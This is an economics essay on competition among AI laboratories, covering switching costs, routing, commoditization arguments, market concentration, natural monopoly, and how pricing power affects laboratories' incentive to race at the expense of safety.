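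Price and benchmark scores did not explain these choices well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60 per cent on a popular coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 per cent, yet programmers used Sonnet more. Fradkin concluded that models differ in kind as well as in quality, so some people prefer one and some another even at the same price. That would let a laboratory without the best model keep a markup.

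The evidence is weaker than it appears, because OpenRouter's total use rose about fivefold in those three months. A rival whose use stayed flat kept its existing users but lost four fifths of its market share, and may have lost most of the new users to Google. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the study was also free, with usage limits.

Fradkin also found that popular apps used several models at once. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code relied mainly on Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. This suggests that customers can switch easily, although each of an app's users may have used only one model. Demirer and colleagues later looked at individual firms on Microsoft's cloud. The share using more than one model rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of those firms still relied on a single model for over 90 per cent of their use. The cloud offered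 few non-OpenAI models at the time, so some firms may have been using Claude or Gemini elsewhere.

Firms seem to pick one model, use it for nearly everything, and switch within months when another suits them better. The ten models that handled about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 did not exist that February. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early that year and Google's passed 40 per cent by the middle, but xAI took a large part of both companies' shares in late August with a new coding model.

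### Sending each request to the cheapest adequate model

Routing tools make switching even easier. A developer connects once to a service such as OpenRouter, which offered more than 400 models in August 2026, and can then change models by editing a line of text. The simplest kind of routing finds the cheapest or fastest host for one open-weight model. A more ambitious kind chooses a model for each request, sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model.

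Since it is difficult to know in advance which work is hard, a router can try the cheap model first, check the result, and pass the task on only if it fails. Call the cheap model's cost c, the cost of the check v, the expensive model's cost C, and the share of tasks that the cheap model completes f. The average cost of a task is

c + v + (1 − f)C

This is less than C when f exceeds (c + v)/C. The long coding session described earlier would cost about $0.19 on GPT-6 Luna and $11.78 on Claude Fable 5.1. If a check costs 30 cents, trying Luna first saves money if it succeeds more than about 4 per cent of the time. If it succeeds half the time, the average cost falls to $6.38.

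The saving depends on how reliably the check catches bad work. If one extra piece of bad work gets through in every 20 sessions, and each costs $108 to find and repair, the whole saving of $5.40 a session is gone. Routing therefore works best where checking is cheap and reliable, as when code has to pass a set of tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly predicts that open-weight models will gain most in repetitive automation, while closed laboratories might pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback.

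Changing models partway through a session costs a little more because the new model has no cached results to reuse. An average agent request of 86,200 tokens costs about 2 cents on Fable 5.1 if all of it is cached. The first request after switching to GPT-6.1 Sol would cost 17 cents, or roughly 15 cents more. After that, the same text would cost less than 1 cent.

OpenRouter charges customers a 5.5 per cent fee when they buy credit, so to be worth using it has to save them more than that or spare them some trouble. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) says that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy it for more than $7 billion, a few months after investors had reportedly valued it at $1.3 billion. Stripe presumably expects businesses to keep using many models.

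### The argument that inference will become a commodity

In *Up the Stack*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur argue that competition will push the price of inference towards marginal cost once the market matures, and that laboratories will therefore look for profit in products and services that customers find hard to leave. They base the price prediction on Bertrand's model and several premises about AI.

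Narayanan and Kapur's most important premise is that models are largely undifferentiated. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that behave alike, hundreds of benchmarks let buyers see how close they are, and cheaper models are good enough for a growing share of work. But customers still pay a great deal for the best model. OpenAI charged five times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6.1 Sol, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models. Narayanan and Kapur accept that laboratories have to upgrade their models constantly, and expect the pace to slow. If it doesn't, a laboratory could keep earning a markup on each new model for the few months before others catch up. The premise looks right for routine work such as processing invoices, but so far it looks wrong for the hardest work.

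They also argue that the leading laboratories have similar costs, because knowledge spreads quickly and all of them train in much the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic spent almost the same amount per dollar of revenue in 2025, which supports this. But Google designs its own AI chips, and laboratories that signed contracts at different times pay different prices for computing. Costs would have to be very similar for a pure price war to remove all profit. If Google could supply a million tokens for $3 and its rivals for $4, it could charge just under $4 and keep nearly a quarter of its revenue as profit.

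Bertrand's model assumes that each seller can serve the whole market. Narayanan and Kapur think AI companies effectively can, apart from a temporary shortage of chips. The best argument against them comes from the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman, who showed in 1983 that if sellers have to build capacity before they set prices, prices can stay above marginal cost even when the products are identical. Each seller builds less than it would need to take the whole market, so none gains much by undercutting. AI companies do book their computing well in advance. But Anthropic has made commitments of about $895 billion, so it doesn't seem to be holding back, and the industry may overbuild instead.

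Another premise is that sellers can change prices freely and will not collude, since models just below the frontier compete fiercely. The price cuts of summer 2026 fit this well, but in September Anthropic and OpenAI charged exactly the same prices for their best models. They could do that without an agreement, because each can see the other's prices immediately and has little to gain from a price cut that it expects the other to match within days. Such matching would be fragile, because a third company with a comparable model could undercut both.

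The last premise, that switching costs are minimal, is true of large customers who buy tokens through an API. Suppose that moving takes two engineers a month of testing and costs $40,000. Over three years, that is less than 0.3 per cent of the bill for a company that spends $5 million a year on tokens, but 27 per cent for one that spends $50,000 a year. A small customer may therefore sensibly ignore a much cheaper rival.

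Narayanan and Kapur add that laboratories could not make up for thin margins by selling more. They calculate that recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years at a net margin of 5 per cent would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. This is too high because net margin is what remains after all costs, including the yearly cost of data centres wearing out, so the investment is counted twice. If that yearly cost were half of the industry's total costs, a 5 per cent margin would require about $1.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion in revenue a year. That is still more than the revenue that either OpenAI's or Anthropic's valuation assumed in ten years' time.

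Margins in 2026 do not yet show prices approaching marginal cost. Anthropic's gross margin rose to about 85 per cent while open-weight models were improving and taking a larger share of tokens. Narayanan and Kapur would call this a passing stage, comparing it to early American railways, which earned good returns until capacity caught up with demand. The comparison is fair, but it means that no margin from these years could be evidence against their view. Margins after chips become plentiful would be a better test.

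### Products that are hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur also claim that laboratories will escape by moving "up the stack", from selling tokens to selling things built on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude Code and agents that work inside a company like an employee. Enterprise software firms have kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades this way. Broadcom's pricing of VMware is one example.

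An embedded agent is expensive to replace because it accumulates memories of past work, indexed documents, custom instructions and connections to other systems, all specific to one customer. Suppose a company pays $5 million a year for such an agent and would spend $3 million rebuilding all this with a rival. If the company compares prices over three years, the laboratory could charge up to $1 million a year more than the rival before switching would save the company money. Staff may also forget how to do the work unaided or grow attached to a model, as ChatGPT users had to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to bring back after withdrawing it in 2025.

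There are good reasons to doubt that laboratories will manage to tie customers to their agents. Microsoft and Google already sell the software that most offices use, and can add an assistant at no visible extra charge. The data that would tie a customer to an agent usually sits in systems owned by companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Large buyers, many of whom have been through something like the VMware price rises, can insist on the right to take their data with them. Narayanan and Kapur raise most of these difficulties themselves. They also doubt that laboratories will soon be able to charge for results instead of tokens. If a laboratory charged for each customer complaint resolved, for example, the buyer would put several complaints into one ticket and the laboratory would close tickets without solving them.

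Contracts have created little lock-in so far. Customers had guaranteed Anthropic $13.8 billion of future revenue, which was less than 11 weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate, though its discounts for multi-year contracts should raise the guaranteed amount. For now its customers stay mostly by choice, and a laboratory that fell six months behind could lose many customers before its computing contracts ran out.

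## How many laboratories the market can support

A laboratory has to pay for research out of the revenue left after the cost of serving its customers. The more laboratories share the same customers, the less each one has for research, so a market of a given size can support only a limited number.

In the extreme case, called a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If C is total cost and Q is the quantity the market needs, then C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for every split of Q into Q₁ and Q₂. High fixed costs push a market toward natural monopoly because two firms would each have to pay them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a factory that could make all the world's ping-pong balls. A second factory would be a waste, and competition between the two would push the price down to marginal cost, as in Bertrand's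 model. But if the first factory is full and people want more balls, a new firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could.

### How thinner margins reduce the number

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue an AI laboratory needs. In the first half of 2026 it spent 15 per cent of its revenue on serving customers and 30 per cent on other operating costs, which left 55 per cent for research. Its research spending in that period was equivalent to about $19.4 billion a year, so it needed revenue of about $35 billion a year to break even.

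The table assumes that all laboratories have the same costs and equal shares of $150 billion in annual sales, and that demand has an elasticity of 1, so customers spend the same total whatever the price.

| Price of a token, compared with early 2026 | Gross margin | Left for research | Revenue each laboratory needs | Laboratories the market supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 per cent | 55 per cent | $35 billion | 4 |
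| 50 per cent | 70 per cent | 40 per cent | $49 billion | 3 |
| 30 per cent | 50 per cent | 20 per cent | $97 billion | 1 |
| 25 per cent | 40 per cent | 10 per cent | $194 billion | 0 |

In the last row, no laboratory could afford research on Anthropic's scale. Prices would probably not stay that low, because a single remaining laboratory could raise them again.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

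If research still cost $19.4 billion a year and margins did not change, a market of $300 billion would support eight laboratories. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why a larger market often does not support more firms. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Technology sets exogenous sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory, while firms choose how much to spend on endogenous ones, such as advertising and research. When a market grows, each percentage point of market share becomes more valuable, so firms spend more to win it. This extra spending can raise costs enough that the larger market has no room for new firms.

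Sutton tested this on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could support many small sellers in industries that advertised little, such as flour, but a few firms dominated even the largest markets in industries that advertised heavily, such as breakfast cereals.

A simple model shows how this could work in AI. Suppose that laboratory i spends Fᵢ on research and that its share of sales is Fᵢᵃ/ΣFⱼᵃ, where a measures how strongly customers respond to better models. The laboratories keep a margin m, before research, on total sales of S. Each one increases its research until another dollar of it brings in only a dollar. With N identical laboratories, each therefore spends

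F = a × m × S × (N − 1)/N²

Each laboratory earns mS/N before research, so it breaks even only if a(N − 1)/N is 1 or less. When a is above 1, that means

N ≤ a/(a − 1)

The number of laboratories the market can support does not depend on the size of the market. If a is 1.25, the limit is five. With sales of $150 billion and a margin of 55 per cent, each of the five spends $16.5 billion on research. If a sixth entered, each of the six would lose about $0.6 billion a year. If sales double, each of the five spends $33 billion, and there is still no room for a sixth. If a is 1 or less, there is no such limit.

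The number of laboratories in this model doesn't depend on the margin either, so a price war shrinks research budgets but does not reduce it. In practice, a laboratory probably has to spend some minimum to stay near the frontier, and if budgets fall below that, the earlier table is the better guide.

Spending on AI has grown roughly as Sutton's theory would predict. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on computing for frontier AI systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Anthropic's revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, and its computing bill rose 2.9-fold. Part of that bill was for serving customers, though, and laboratories also spend in anticipation of future sales.

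Sutton's work also suggests two reasons why the AI market might support more firms. He and Avner Shaked showed in 1983 that the limit on the number of firms depends on better products costing more to develop but not much more to supply. Better AI models often cost more to run, which leaves room for cheaper ones. Sutton later found that research-heavy industries can stay fragmented if different customers need different technology, as with liquid flow meters. This second reason probably applies less to AI, because the same general model can write code, check invoices and answer customers' questions.

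### Who dominated the older markets, and who got the money

In each of the older markets, a few firms dominated at least one layer of the business. The CMA found that the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, accounted for roughly 70 per cent of UK streams. Streaming services are less concentrated, with Spotify having about a third of the world's paying users.

| Market | Dominant firms | Share | What buyers paid | Who received the money |
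|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ebook shops, 2009 | Amazon | Nearly 90 per cent | $9.99 for many bestsellers | Publishers received about $13 a copy, and Amazon lost about $3 |
| Recorded music in the UK, 2021 | Universal, Sony and Warner | About 70 per cent | £9.99 a month | About 55 per cent went to owners of recordings, 15 per cent to owners of songs and 30 per cent to the service |
| PC operating systems, late 1990s | Microsoft | Over 95 per cent | $50 to $70, within the price of a PC | Microsoft, at a gross margin of about 92 per cent |

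Buyers did not pay especially high prices for ebooks, music or software. Ebook prices rose in 2010, even as Apple gave readers a second large shop, because publishers took control of prices at the same time. Music subscriptions became cheaper in real terms, and Windows cost far less than the $1,800 that Microsoft's economist calculated a monopolist would charge.

The dominant firms usually received most of the profit. Record companies took the largest part of each subscription. Microsoft received only a small part of the price of a PC but kept nearly all of what it received. It made about $60 on a $65 copy of Windows, before development costs, while a PC maker that kept 5 per cent of a $1,000 sale made $50. Amazon was the exception, because each publisher was the only source of its own titles, and that mattered more than Amazon's market share.

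The laboratories also buy from more concentrated markets. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in 2023, and three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its third-quarter revenue on computing. Spotify pays about two thirds of its revenue to rights holders, but a laboratory can switch to another cloud company more easily than Spotify can do without Universal's songs.

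### Measuring concentration

Regulators often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market have an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and a market of N equal firms has an HHI of 10,000/N.

Du estimated that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration for AI inference fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 a year later and 2,086 in early 2026. This is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8 over the three years. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent in that period, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months. The four largest firms still had 81 per cent of the market, down from about 95.

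Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated because its index is below 2,500. That threshold comes from the 2010 US merger guidelines. The 2023 guidelines lowered it to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. According to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (October 2025), it was too early to tell how much the guidelines would change courts' decisions.

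The lower threshold matters if laboratories start buying one another. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If OpenAI had 34 per cent of the market and bought a laboratory with 2 per cent, the index would rise by 136, to 2,222. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed a merger illegal if it took the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200, so the presumption would not have applied to this one. The 2023 guidelines lowered those thresholds to 1,800 and 100, so now it would.

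Du had no sales data and estimated market shares from indirect evidence. The OECD also found such data difficult to obtain. Revenue figures allow a rough check. Peterson's valuation exercise used annual revenue of $47 billion for Anthropic and $24 billion for OpenAI. On those figures, the index could be below 1,800 only if the other sellers were all tiny and together earned more than $53 billion a year. Since Google is not tiny, the market was almost certainly still highly concentrated in mid-2026. Anthropic seems to have overtaken OpenAI, the largest firm in Du's estimates, although the two companies count revenue differently.

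Chinese models handle more than half the tokens on OpenRouter, but closed models, most of them American, still receive most of the spending. Spending is the better measure of how many laboratories the market can support, because laboratories need money to pay for research.

The index also does not measure how often the leader changes. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also found that the number of developers whose models offered the best performance available at some price rose from 2 to 8 in three years. A model usually kept that position for only a few months. Microsoft, by contrast, has led in PC operating systems for decades.

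### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Tejas Narechania, a law professor, argues that AI could be a natural monopoly. Training costs a lot and each answer costs little, so the average cost of an answer keeps falling as a laboratory gains users. Users also supply data that the laboratory can use to improve its models, which attracts more users.

Korinek and Vipra make a similar argument about fixed costs but are less sure where it leads. As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. They think this helped persuade some start-ups to give up in 2024. Microsoft, for example, hired most of the AI company Inflection's staff and paid $650 million to license its technology. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether it would grow faster than the cost of competing in it. They also describe a feedback loop in which a laboratory with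 better models uses them to build the next ones faster, and eventually gets far ahead of its competitors.

Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly because training is cheap compared with the demand for it. They say a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run can bring in more than $10 billion. Accounts published since then make this look much too optimistic, because a laboratory also pays for experiments, staff and the next model. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue.

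Goldstein and Salib's argument about followers is better. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Less than two years later, DeepSeek trained a stronger model for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power. If it rises with the tenth root of computing power, for example, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power can reach 79 per cent of the leader's performance. Companies can therefore keep entering just behind the frontier, and the prices of open-weight models show that they do.

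Fast followers shorten the time each leading laboratory has to recover its research costs, so the market can support fewer laboratories at the frontier. They are good evidence against a monopoly over AI as a whole, but the frontier could still have only two or three companies.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that users' data gives the largest laboratory much of an advantage. Laboratories now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and its developers reinforce whatever worked. This method depends more on well-designed problems than on a large number of users. They add that customers like different models for different work, which would let several laboratories survive even if one could serve everybody more cheaply. Fradkin's study of new releases on OpenRouter also suggests that customers like different models for different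 work.

The AI market is more likely to be a natural oligopoly, with room for a few firms, than a natural monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI charged identical prices for their best models in September 2026, so neither seemed to have pulled far ahead. The feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe is the main reason this could change.

### More choice now, fewer sellers later

Laboratories that cannot cover their costs during a price war can continue for as long as investors will fund them. OpenAI expected to spend more than it earned over the years to 2030. In the earlier table, halving the price reduces the number of laboratories the market supports from four to three, but the fourth might survive for years on investors' money. In the meantime, customers pay half as much and have one more model to choose from than their spending can support.

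Korinek and Vipra compare AI laboratories to the online platforms of the 2000s, many of which lost money for years in the hope of becoming dominant. Most gave up, and the few that survived earned monopoly profits. At the end of 2024, they thought AI prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Anthropic's thin gross margin in early 2025 fits that description, but the margin then recovered without any of the leading laboratories leaving the market. Growing demand and lower costs can therefore end a squeeze on margins before it forces anyone out.

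If a laboratory fails, prices may not rise at once, because someone else will probably take over its chips. Customers would lose more by missing out on the models it would have built next. The surviving laboratories could raise prices for the hardest work, but open-weight models would limit what they could charge for routine jobs. In the long run, several laboratories might survive on very thin margins if the market became large enough. Goldstein and Salib imagine four companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion in revenue and a profit margin of 1 per cent. If research had to be funded from that profit, each could spend $100 billion a year on it, five times Anthropic's rate in early 2026.

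The laboratories with the best models would not necessarily survive a long price war. Netscape lost to a free browser from Microsoft, which earned its money from other products. Google can fund AI from its advertising income, as Meta did when it gave away its Llama models. Anthropic has no other business to support it, so it would have to cover any losses with money from its investors.

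## How pricing power changes the incentive to race

A laboratory threatened by a price war can try to stay ahead of its rivals instead of matching their prices. It is racing if it spends more on its next model, or releases it sooner, than it would without rivals. It may do this partly by cutting safety work, such as testing a model before release. Pricing power can encourage racing if a laboratory has to be ahead to have it, and discourage racing if it doesn't.

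### What a lead is worth

The commercial value of a lead is roughly the extra margin it brings each month, multiplied by the number of months until a good substitute appears. Suppose a laboratory sells 100 trillion tokens a month, at $10 per million while its model is the best and $4 per million once a rival matches it. The lead is then worth $600 million a month, so a three-month lead is worth $1.8 billion and an eight-month lead $4.8 billion. Spending an extra $3 billion to get ahead pays only if the lead lasts more than five months.

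This leaves out any advantage the laboratory keeps afterwards. Some customers who came for the best model will stay because switching is a nuisance, and a better model can also help build the next one.

Leads in frontier AI are short. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the example above, losing six weeks of a lead would cost about $830 million.

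### Two laboratories and $3 billion

Suppose two laboratories each choose between normal training, which costs $5 billion, and accelerated training, which costs $8 billion. Their total margin, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving customers, is $24 billion. If both make the same choice, they split it equally. If only one accelerates, it gets $18 billion and the other gets $6 billion. The table shows one laboratory's profit in billions of dollars.

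| | Rival trains normally | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Train normally | 7 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 10 | 4 |

A laboratory earns $3 billion more by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and each makes $4 billion. If both had trained normally, each would have made $7 billion.

Now suppose the total margin shrinks to $8 billion, and a laboratory that accelerates alone takes $6 billion and leaves its rival $2 billion. Accelerating still costs an extra $3 billion but adds only $2 billion of margin, so both laboratories train normally. Each loses $1 billion, because its $4 billion share of the margin does not cover the cost of normal training.

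In this game, accelerating adds a quarter of the total margin, so it pays when the total is above $12 billion. Both laboratories can cover the cost of normal training if the total is at least $10 billion, so they train normally without losing money only when it is between $10 billion and $12 billion. At $14 billion, each would make $2 billion from normal training, but both accelerate and each loses $1 billion. Racing can therefore leave a market unable to support two laboratories when it could otherwise have supported both.

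### When equal models earn nothing

A company's incentive to accelerate depends on how much more it would earn by leading than by being level with its rivals. Fierce price competition can widen that difference, so thinner margins do not always slow the race.

Suppose that laboratories with equally good models cut their prices to marginal cost, as in Bertrand's model, and earn no margin. A laboratory that is alone in the lead can charge for the difference in quality and earns a margin of $8 billion. The table compares margins in this market with those in the two markets above and in one where customers rarely leave their supplier. Margins are in billions of dollars, before training costs.

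| Market | Leader | Equal | Laggard | Gain from getting ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Small margin | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Price war between equals | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Customers who rarely leave | 13 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

A laboratory gains more by getting ahead in the price war than in the market with the large margin, even though a leader in the price war earns less than half as much. The laboratory would pay the extra $3 billion if it expected its rival to train normally, but not if it expected the rival to accelerate, because catching up would only restart the price war. A laboratory that commits publicly to a huge data centre may therefore discourage its rival from trying to keep up.

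Where customers rarely leave, the total margin is again $24 billion when the laboratories are equal, but getting ahead adds only $1 billion, so both laboratories train normally and make $7 billion each. Switching costs can slow a race among established laboratories. They probably speed it up while customers are still choosing, because a laboratory that wins a customer will keep it for years.

### Incumbents and challengers

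Since at least 1962, economists have argued about whether monopolists innovate. That year, Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist's new product partly replaces the profits it already earns. If a lab without rivals earns $10 billion a year and would earn $14 billion with a better model, it gains $4 billion a year from building one. A newcomer whose model made the old one worthless would gain the whole $14 billion. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

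Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the incumbent also has to consider what happens if the newcomer gets there first. Suppose the two would then share the market, with $4 billion for the incumbent and $6 billion for the newcomer. Getting there first is worth $10 billion to the incumbent, the $14 billion it would earn by winning minus the $4 billion it would earn by losing, but only $6 billion to the newcomer. The incumbent should outspend the newcomer whenever one seller earns more than two competing sellers do together. Jennifer Reinganum showed a year later that the newcomer can outspend the incumbent if nobody knows when the research will succeed, because an incumbent that hurries mostly replaces its own profits sooner.

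The replacement effect is probably weak in AI. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, so a laboratory that delays a new model to protect sales of an old one does not protect them for long. The laboratories are much closer to the situation Gilbert and Newbery describe, in which a rival threatens to develop the new product first.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined these ideas in 2005. In their theory, more competition makes evenly matched firms innovate faster to escape it, while firms that have fallen behind give up because catching up earns them little. The price war in the table has both effects. They tested the theory on British companies from 1973 to 1994, measuring competition with Lerner's margin and innovation with patents, and found that innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition. Aamir Hashmi later repeated the test with American companies and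 found a mildly negative relationship, so the British pattern is not a dependable guide to AI. The distinction between evenly matched firms and those that have fallen behind is more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic looked close to level in September 2026, so tougher price competition would probably make both try harder to get ahead.

### Did Microsoft slow down?

The history of Internet Explorer suggests that a firm without serious rivals may improve its product much more slowly. Microsoft released six main versions of the browser between August 1995 and August 2001, while competing with Netscape. By 2002 Internet Explorer accounted for more than 90 per cent of browser use. Microsoft did not release the seventh version until October 2006, nearly two years after Firefox, a free rival, had begun to win users.

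Other things changed besides competition. Microsoft moved many engineers to security work in those years, including on the browser, and the next version of Windows was badly delayed. Microsoft also had less reason to improve Internet Explorer once Netscape no longer threatened Windows. But five years is a long gap, and Firefox is the most likely reason it ended.

A firm without a strong rival does not always slow down. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated in 2011 that Intel would have improved its processors 4.2 per cent faster without its rival AMD. Intel had to compete with its own old chips, as Microsoft did with old copies of Windows. AI customers pay again for every answer, so a laboratory whose customers could not leave would have less of this pressure to improve. It could keep charging for the same model, as Adobe can with subscriptions.

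### Racing at the expense of safety

The payoffs in the two-laboratory game are purely financial. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has some skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if a rival's safe success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

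Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.4. If the leader were perfectly safe, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, and would prefer that to losing, which is worth 0.6 to it. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety until the follower no longer gains by overtaking. That happens at a safety level of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, where overtaking and losing are both worth 0.3 to the follower. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and it rises to 75 per cent if enmity is 0.8.

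*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows with the number of teams and, surprisingly, with how much they know about one another. The model doesn't include prices, but pricing power could raise enmity in this sense. A company minds a loss more if the winner takes nearly all the profit than if the losers keep most of their customers.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing for a commercial prize under a shared risk of catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its computing to spend on making models more capable during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, a laboratory's chance of winning the prize depends on how early it finishes, and a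 one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Each laboratory compares the cost of another month's delay with the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. It accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan assumes three laboratories (N), a monthly discount rate (r) of 0.25 per cent, a value of 7.5 per cent for κ, which measures how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and a prize worth half the value the industry would have at the end (π). These values give about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule that maximized their joint profit, the laboratories would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent, since one of them would win the prize anyway.

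| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Head start counts half as much | 8 per cent | 29 months | 49 per cent |
| Head start does not affect the prize | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| Common rule | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |
| Two laboratories racing | 11 per cent | 28 months | 53 per cent |
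| Four laboratories racing | 95 per cent | 15 months | 81 per cent |

Because κ and π are multiplied, halving the prize's share would have the same effect as halving the importance of a head start. Anything that makes leadership less profitable would therefore slow this race, such as customers switching easily to a later model. A price war that drove out one of the three laboratories would also slow it.

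These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing on research, and chose κ to fit. The model also ignores what the laboratories earn from customers during the race, so it cannot include the price war between equals, in which thin margins make a lead more valuable.

Safety can also help a laboratory sell its models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a laboratory's AI. In that model, the laboratory gains from investing in safety even if accidents do not harm its own reputation, and how much it invests depends strongly on how those companies compete. This suggests that not all safety spending is a competitive loss, though the argument applies better to faults customers notice than to a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

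### Are the laboratories racing?

Anthropic spends most of its revenue on research, but that alone does not prove it is racing. A lab with no rivals might also spend heavily if better models brought in enough new customers.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, calculated the most profitable amount for a monopolist to spend on training. They assume that a larger model trained on more data is better, so customers will pay more for each token, but that it costs more to train and run. They first assume that each doubling of quality adds the same number of dollars to the highest price customers will pay. Actual training spending has grown beyond the most profitable level under that assumption. It matches the monopolist's best choice only if the highest price barely flattens as quality rises, so that doubling the quality of a good model raises that price by roughly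 70 per cent.

The gap could be a sign of racing, since the calculation leaves out competitors. It could also mean that the laboratories expect very strong demand for better models, and Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough in the first half of 2026 to make that expectation reasonable. The two explanations are hard to separate because a laboratory that wants to race also has reason to believe optimistic forecasts.

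Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, and that it would not slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The prospectus also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence about motives. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, so it has more legal room than most companies to give up profit.

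A month later, Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. Besides the six-week delay, it held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and began moving more than 100 staff into alignment, security and safeguards work. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and attributed the difference to investor pressure to keep pace.

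Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the delay, to $98.85, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have hoped that a law would soon slow Anthropic's rivals too, or the shares may have been recovering after falling below their $83 offer price the week before.

### A common waiting period

Each laboratory in the two-player game would earn $3 billion more under a rule that made both train normally, so both would welcome one. It is therefore unsurprising that companies ask for a slower race while continuing to race. In July, 1,134 AI company employees asked the US government for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

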